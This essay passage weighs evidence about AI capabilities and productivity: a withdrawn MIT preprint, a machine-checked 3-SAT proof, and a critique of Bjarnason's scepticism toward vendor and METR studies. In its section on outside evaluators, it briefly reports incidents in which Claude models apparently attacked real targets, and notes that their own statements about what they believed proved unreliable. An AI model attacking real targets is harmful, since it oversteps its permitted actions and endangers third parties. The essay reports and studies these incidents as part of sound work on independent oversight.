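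Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, puts more of the responsibility on researchers. The paper on AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, called it "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the games had built it. A journalist could repeat those phrases accurately and still mislead readers. Thais argues that investors who expect quick results reward exaggeration, and that press coverage then shapes what researchers imagine their systems can do.

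A preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows that a claim can spread widely before anyone checks it. In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics posted a study of an AI tool at an unnamed company's research laboratory. The study covered about a thousand scientists and reported that those who had the tool discovered 44% more new materials. Two eminent MIT economists praised it and newspapers reported it before a journal had accepted it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn.

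Nobody outside could have rerun the study, because the data were confidential. Peer review might not have caught the problem either, since reviewers normally take an author's data as given. (Early publicity does not always end this way: a 2023 experiment on writing with ChatGPT also made news as a preprint, and later passed review.)

Two papers on AI and new materials passed review and appeared in *Nature* in 2023, but other scientists disputed them. One announced 2.2 million new materials, and the other described a robotic laboratory that had made 41. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known, while a sample of 250 compounds from the larger collection was mostly junk. Critics could examine published data, which readers of the MIT preprint did not have, and those data mattered more here for catching errors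 than a reviewer's approval. Corrections still spread slowly, and the same article cites a finding that only 3% of the papers citing a study that failed to replicate also cite the failed attempt.

### A closed model and an open proof

In October 2026, closed models produced a result that anybody can check, about a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them, the task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method would need at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst cases. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis.

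OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic posted its own proof in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The "o(n)" means the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, approaching zero, as the problem grows, which the hypothesis ruled out. An internal research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's algorithm.

Outsiders can check these results without access to either company's model, because both companies translated their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify that every step follows from the ones before. A sceptic can run the check at home, and has to read only the definitions and the final statement to see what the proof establishes. Such translations used to be slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate of one working week per page of an undergraduate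 textbook.

Researchers also posted simpler proofs within days, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote about the result that same week in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass had used ChatGPT extensively but said the main ideas behind their constructions were their own. A short proof is valuable even after a computer has checked a long one, because it can show people why the result is true. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as understood by humans in only "some parts".

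In 2023, Bjarnason advised disbelieving vendors until independent research supported them. This result met that standard within days, although the models remained closed. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient for this kind of work, since people can verify the solution without knowing anything about its source.

A correct proof still doesn't show how often the model fails or how the company trained it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) raised this issue about ten earlier proofs from OpenAI, which the company said had cost less than $2,000 each. OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution, and Willison also wanted to see the prompts. If the model had solved one problem in ten, each proof would really have cost up to $20,000. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know its success rate. A historian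 might also want to know which human ideas were in the training data, and checking the proof cannot reveal them.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders need access to the company to answer questions about failure rates and training. In 2023, ARC had early versions of GPT-4 but could not train them further. By September 2026, METR, an evaluation group that grew out of ARC's testing team, had much broader terms for investigating the Claude incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially covered eight weeks and could be extended.

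Preparing for METR's investigation had already improved the evidence. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, and staff noticed this only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic also corrected its July statement that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what a model said to make strong claims about what the model believed. This supports Bjarnason's case for outside scrutiny and his view that a company can be sincere and still get its own results wrong.

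Most researchers have far less access than METR. Anthropic published one of the incident transcripts, so anyone can dispute Anthropic's interpretation of that case. One of the models, though, was an internal research system, and another was an early version that the company never released. Anthropic has published figures for how often some of its models repeated the behaviour in simulations, but a university laboratory without an agreement cannot rerun those tests under the same conditions.

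## Vendor-funded research and claims about productivity

A researcher can test whether a model saves people time without seeing its training data, by letting some people use the model, keeping it from others, and comparing how long each group takes. Universities can run these studies, but so can vendors, who have the most to gain from a good result.

### Advocacy research

Bjarnason, in *Why you should ignore most AI research you hear about*, gave his readers a rule of thumb in 2023. If most of a study's authors work for the vendor or a major partner, readers can ignore it, because they already know what it will be like:

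- It will generally show positive effects.
- The effects will not be too positive, so that people believe them.
- The authors will solemnly acknowledge at least one potential problem and then dismiss it.
- Nobody will be able to replicate it, because some essential part of the code or data is private.

Bjarnason calls this advocacy research, and compares it to what an advertising agency would produce for a client who wanted a scientific-sounding promotion. The researchers may not realise they are doing it. People who have worked with a system for years avoid its faults out of habit, so the faults don't show up in their experiments. Bjarnason also expects companies to withhold bad results. He cites Google, where managers wanted to suppress a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, one of the company's AI ethics researchers.

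Bjarnason names four biases that can make a tool look better than it is. Demand characteristics are cues that lead participants to behave as they think the researcher wants. The novelty effect is an improvement that comes from trying anything new. In the observer-expectancy effect, the experimenter's hopes influence the outcome. The Barnum effect, or Forer effect, is people's tendency to accept a vague, general statement as an accurate description of themselves, and horoscopes and stage psychics rely on it. In a May 2023 note, Bjarnason suggested that training chatbots on people's ratings exploits this tendency, because answers that feel accurate get better ratings whether or not they are true.

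The rule is quick to apply, but two of its criteria do little to distinguish bad research from good. Moderate effects are common in honest work, and careful researchers in any field admit limitations. Private code or data is a more serious fault. Some vendors' papers also don't fit the pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Google researchers drew attention to how inconsistently the best models answer easy questions.

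Bjarnason doesn't quite follow the rule himself. He looks in vendors' research for what he calls "best-case disasters", admitted problems that he assumes are at least as bad as reported. For example, GitHub said that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions might contain a passage of more than 150 characters matching the training data, and he took the true rate to be at least that high. This is sensible, since a company rarely gains by exaggerating a fault of that kind.

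### The Copilot experiment

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022 for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, so the rule applies.

In "The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity: Evidence from GitHub Copilot", researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server (the software that answers a web browser's requests) in JavaScript, and was timed until the program passed 12 automatic tests. Among the 35 people in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

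Some of the biases on Bjarnason's list could have helped the Copilot group finish faster. The job advert called Copilot an "AI driven productivity tool", so participants could guess what the researchers hoped to find, and the tool was not yet on general sale, so it was probably new to most of them. But the control group also had a good reason to hurry, because the pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 after two and a half hours. The Barnum effect could affect people's opinions of the tool, but not how soon a program passes its tests. Those opinions look unreliable here, because the Copilot users estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, and so did the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about the tool.

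The choice of task is a bigger problem. The participants worked alone on a short, standard exercise and never had to maintain the result. Peng and colleagues say they did not study code quality. Bjarnason argues that a tool can speed up programming over a day but slow it down over a year, by adding defects and leaving programmers less familiar with their own code, and an experiment lasting a few hours could not detect that. The abstract's suggestion that Copilot could help people move into software careers is also weakly supported, because the extra benefit for less experienced programmers narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

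The paper fits the four marks only loosely. The 55.8% reduction in time is large, and the paper includes the advert, instructions and task, so another team could run much the same experiment on a current version of Copilot. Ignoring the result would be a mistake, because it is fairly good evidence that Copilot helped freelancers write a small, familiar kind of program faster, though it is poor evidence for deciding how many programmers a company needs.

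### The ChatGPT writing experiment

The study Bjarnason criticized most thoroughly was *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Noy and Zhang of MIT. They gave professionals two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT. The rest signed up for Overleaf, an editing program they didn't need, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced professionals then graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT. In the published version, which covers 453 people, Noy and Zhang report that ChatGPT reduced the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

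Bjarnason's *The hard truth about productivity research* records his thoughts on rereading the working paper and its appendices. Several of his complaints are sound. Real office writing goes back and forth between colleagues, and nobody finishes it in one half-hour sitting. The tasks were about invented situations, so a false statement would have few consequences for the writer. He called the results "office fan fiction" and thought the graders were rewarding fluency, which is a great strength of language models.

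Noy and Zhang concede much of this. They write that the tasks required neither precise factual accuracy nor knowledge of a particular company, and they expect smaller gains in real work. Winn (2023), in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, adds that Noy and Zhang did not think it feasible to hire fact-checkers. ChatGPT's raw output scored as well as the texts participants had edited, so the graders apparently didn't reward any factual corrections participants made.

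Bjarnason makes a mistake in estimating how much time ChatGPT would save. Participants were asked how often they had done a similar task in the past year, and the top answer was "10+". He says that the answers "max out" there, and infers a saving of 15 minutes "once a month at most". But "10+" means ten or more, so a manager who writes a delicate email every morning would tick the same box as one who writes ten a year. He also noticed that the answers were not reported, took this as a sign that the true figure was below ten, and concluded that ChatGPT might save "a couple of hours of work a year".

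The measured saving was about 11 minutes per task. At that rate, a person would save just under two hours a year by using ChatGPT for ten tasks, about 18 hours by using it for two tasks a week, and more than 40 hours by using it for one every working day. Answers to the survey question don't show which of these is closest. Two months after the experiment, 42% of the people who had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. Weekly use does not prove that a tool saves time, but it suggests that these people had tasks for it more than once a month. The working paper already contained similar results from two weeks after the experiment, which Bjarnason does not mention.

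The study doesn't fit his definition of advocacy research. Noy and Zhang were doctoral students who declared no competing interests and put their data and code online. *Science* published the paper in July 2023, after three referees had read it. Bjarnason was right that the version he read had not been peer reviewed, and it would have been worth waiting for one figure. The share of ChatGPT users who said they had submitted its first answer unedited was 68% in the working paper and 33% in the published one, though the main findings barely changed. In *The polarisation of AI discourse serves nobody except power*, Bjarnason nevertheless wrote that productivity studies seemed "almost purpose-designed to work as marketing". Independent researchers can design an unrealistic experiment, but they have no product to sell, so the criticism has to concern the design.

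### Findings of harm and findings of benefit

Bjarnason tells readers to be much more sceptical of studies that find software beneficial than of studies that find it harmful. He argues that harm is easier to demonstrate. Researchers can count security flaws or copied passages, and obstacles to someone's work are often obvious. The biases he names also tend to favour the tool, so an unfavourable result occurs despite them.

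The argument about bias works if the bias is strong enough. Suppose that 95% of studies of useful tools report a benefit, but so do 90% of studies of useless ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a tool is useful should rise to only 51% after one favourable study, but drop to 33% after one unfavourable study. If the figures were 80% and 30% instead, one favourable study should raise the reader's confidence to 73%. How much to discount a favourable study therefore depends on how likely it was to report a benefit even if the tool were useless.

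Bjarnason writes that a 15% gain is at the low end of what novelty and observer expectancy can produce together, but he cites no source and gives no upper limit, so his explanation could apply to almost any gain. He also says that a true control group for a study in a real workplace would require a parallel dimension where the company had not adopted AI. Researchers usually avoid this problem by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI and comparing the average results with and without it.

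*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment at METR. The researchers wanted more realistic work than the Copilot experiment's toy server, which they thought was unrepresentative and probably similar to much of the model's training data. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

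This strongly supports Bjarnason's view that people misjudge what these tools do for them. The evidence of a slowdown is weaker. The interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%, and a reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown, with both large speedups and large slowdowns still possible. Becker and colleagues also warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same kind of work.

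METR (2026) thinks later AI models probably did speed developers up, but cannot say by how much. In February it reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks that they did not want to do without it, including one who avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

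Bjarnason's list does not include any bias that hides a benefit. If the keenest users and the most suitable tasks drop out of a trial, a useful tool can look useless. Unfavourable findings about productivity therefore need the same scrutiny as favourable ones, although a simple count of security flaws may not.

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. METR doubts that the true gains are so large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. If respondents were off by 39 percentage points, as developers in the earlier trial were, the real saving would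 be 28%. Nobody knows whether the error is still that size, but the example shows that people can greatly overestimate how much a tool helps even when it does help.

Some evidence also supports Bjarnason's worry about the longer term. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent on reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change all grew several times faster. The data are observational, so other changes at the companies may be partly responsible. Still, faster coding helps little if colleagues spend the time saved on checking and repairs.

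### Real projects and a vendor's score

In 2023 Bjarnason complained that almost none of the productivity studies involved real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) addressed a related question by giving AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a job by themselves, real freelance projects that people had been paid to do. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

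If a vendor then announced that its newest model had scored 40% on the same test, a reader who followed Bjarnason's rule would ignore the figure because of who published it, and would have only the score from October 2025. That seems too strict, because outsiders designed the test and even half of the vendor's figure would be eight times the 2025 result. A model that scored 40% would still fail on more than half of the projects, and a client would have to work out which ones. The score also wouldn't measure how much faster a person works with AI.

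### Personal experience and the presumption of bias

Bjarnason's 2025 essay *Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk* argues against the view, which he expects from many programmers, that they don't need studies because they can see the benefit for themselves. *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do* condenses the argument and compares generative models to medicines, whose effects vary so much that nobody can establish the benefits and harms by trying them. He thinks that research on software productivity is mostly marketing, and that most people in technology lack the training to judge it. They therefore rely on colleagues and authorities, who he says are almost certain to be wrong or heavily biased about generative models. Because so much money and so many institutions now depend on AI, he thinks everyone has a reason to be biased. Since outsiders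 cannot tell how much bias has affected a given study, he concludes, "we have to assume it affects all of them".

METR's first trial supports part of the comparison with medicine, because the developers could not tell whether they were working faster. But people can judge some results for themselves. Homeopathic remedies get undeserved credit for curing colds because colds get better anyway, whereas a bug in a program usually stays until someone fixes it. A programmer who asks a model to fix a bug, then reads and tests the change, can therefore tell whether the model fixed it. This doesn't show whether fixing it by hand would have been quicker, or whether the change will cause trouble later.

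Programmers on the forum Hacker News objected to the long essay, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. One complained that nobody could choose a programming language by this reasoning either. Another accepted that people are easily fooled, but thought the reasonable response was to assess the tools carefully and proceed with caution. Simon Willison suggested that Bjarnason might be subject to the biases he described, and hoped he would reassess his beliefs if research contradicted them. Willison didn't expect much good research, because he had found most studies of software productivity disappointing. A defender of the essay agreed that research in the field was poor, and argued that anecdotes could not make up for it.

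Downes (2025) called the essay "a lovely argument" and agreed that intelligence doesn't protect people from being fooled, recalling how a salesman in the Canary Islands got him to overpay for a camera lens. But he objected that "we can't live our lives that way". People have to decide whether to use a tool before the research is complete, and declining to use it is also a decision made on incomplete evidence.

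A more serious objection is that, under Bjarnason's rules, no evidence available now could change his mind. He discounts personal experience because people deceive themselves, vendors' studies because of who wrote them, and independent studies because the bubble affects everyone. He gives more trust to findings of harm. Someone who applied all these rules would keep believing that the tools don't help, even if they did.

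METR's work is a good reason to relax the presumption. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR has contributed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their models, as Willison noted in a post about the first trial. By Bjarnason's reasoning, METR should lean towards the industry. Yet it published a result that embarrassed the industry, and when later data pointed the other way, it explained at length why the data were unreliable. Its willingness to report unfavourable results is a reason to give some belief to any favourable ones it reports.

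Bjarnason wants impartial researchers to study the tools and everyone else to hold off until the AI bubble pops. A crash would remove some of the money that distorts research, but it would not show whether the tools work. The web turned out to be useful even though the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Waiting may also make impartial studies harder. METR already has trouble finding developers who will work without AI for half of their tasks, and it expects the problem to get worse as the tools improve.
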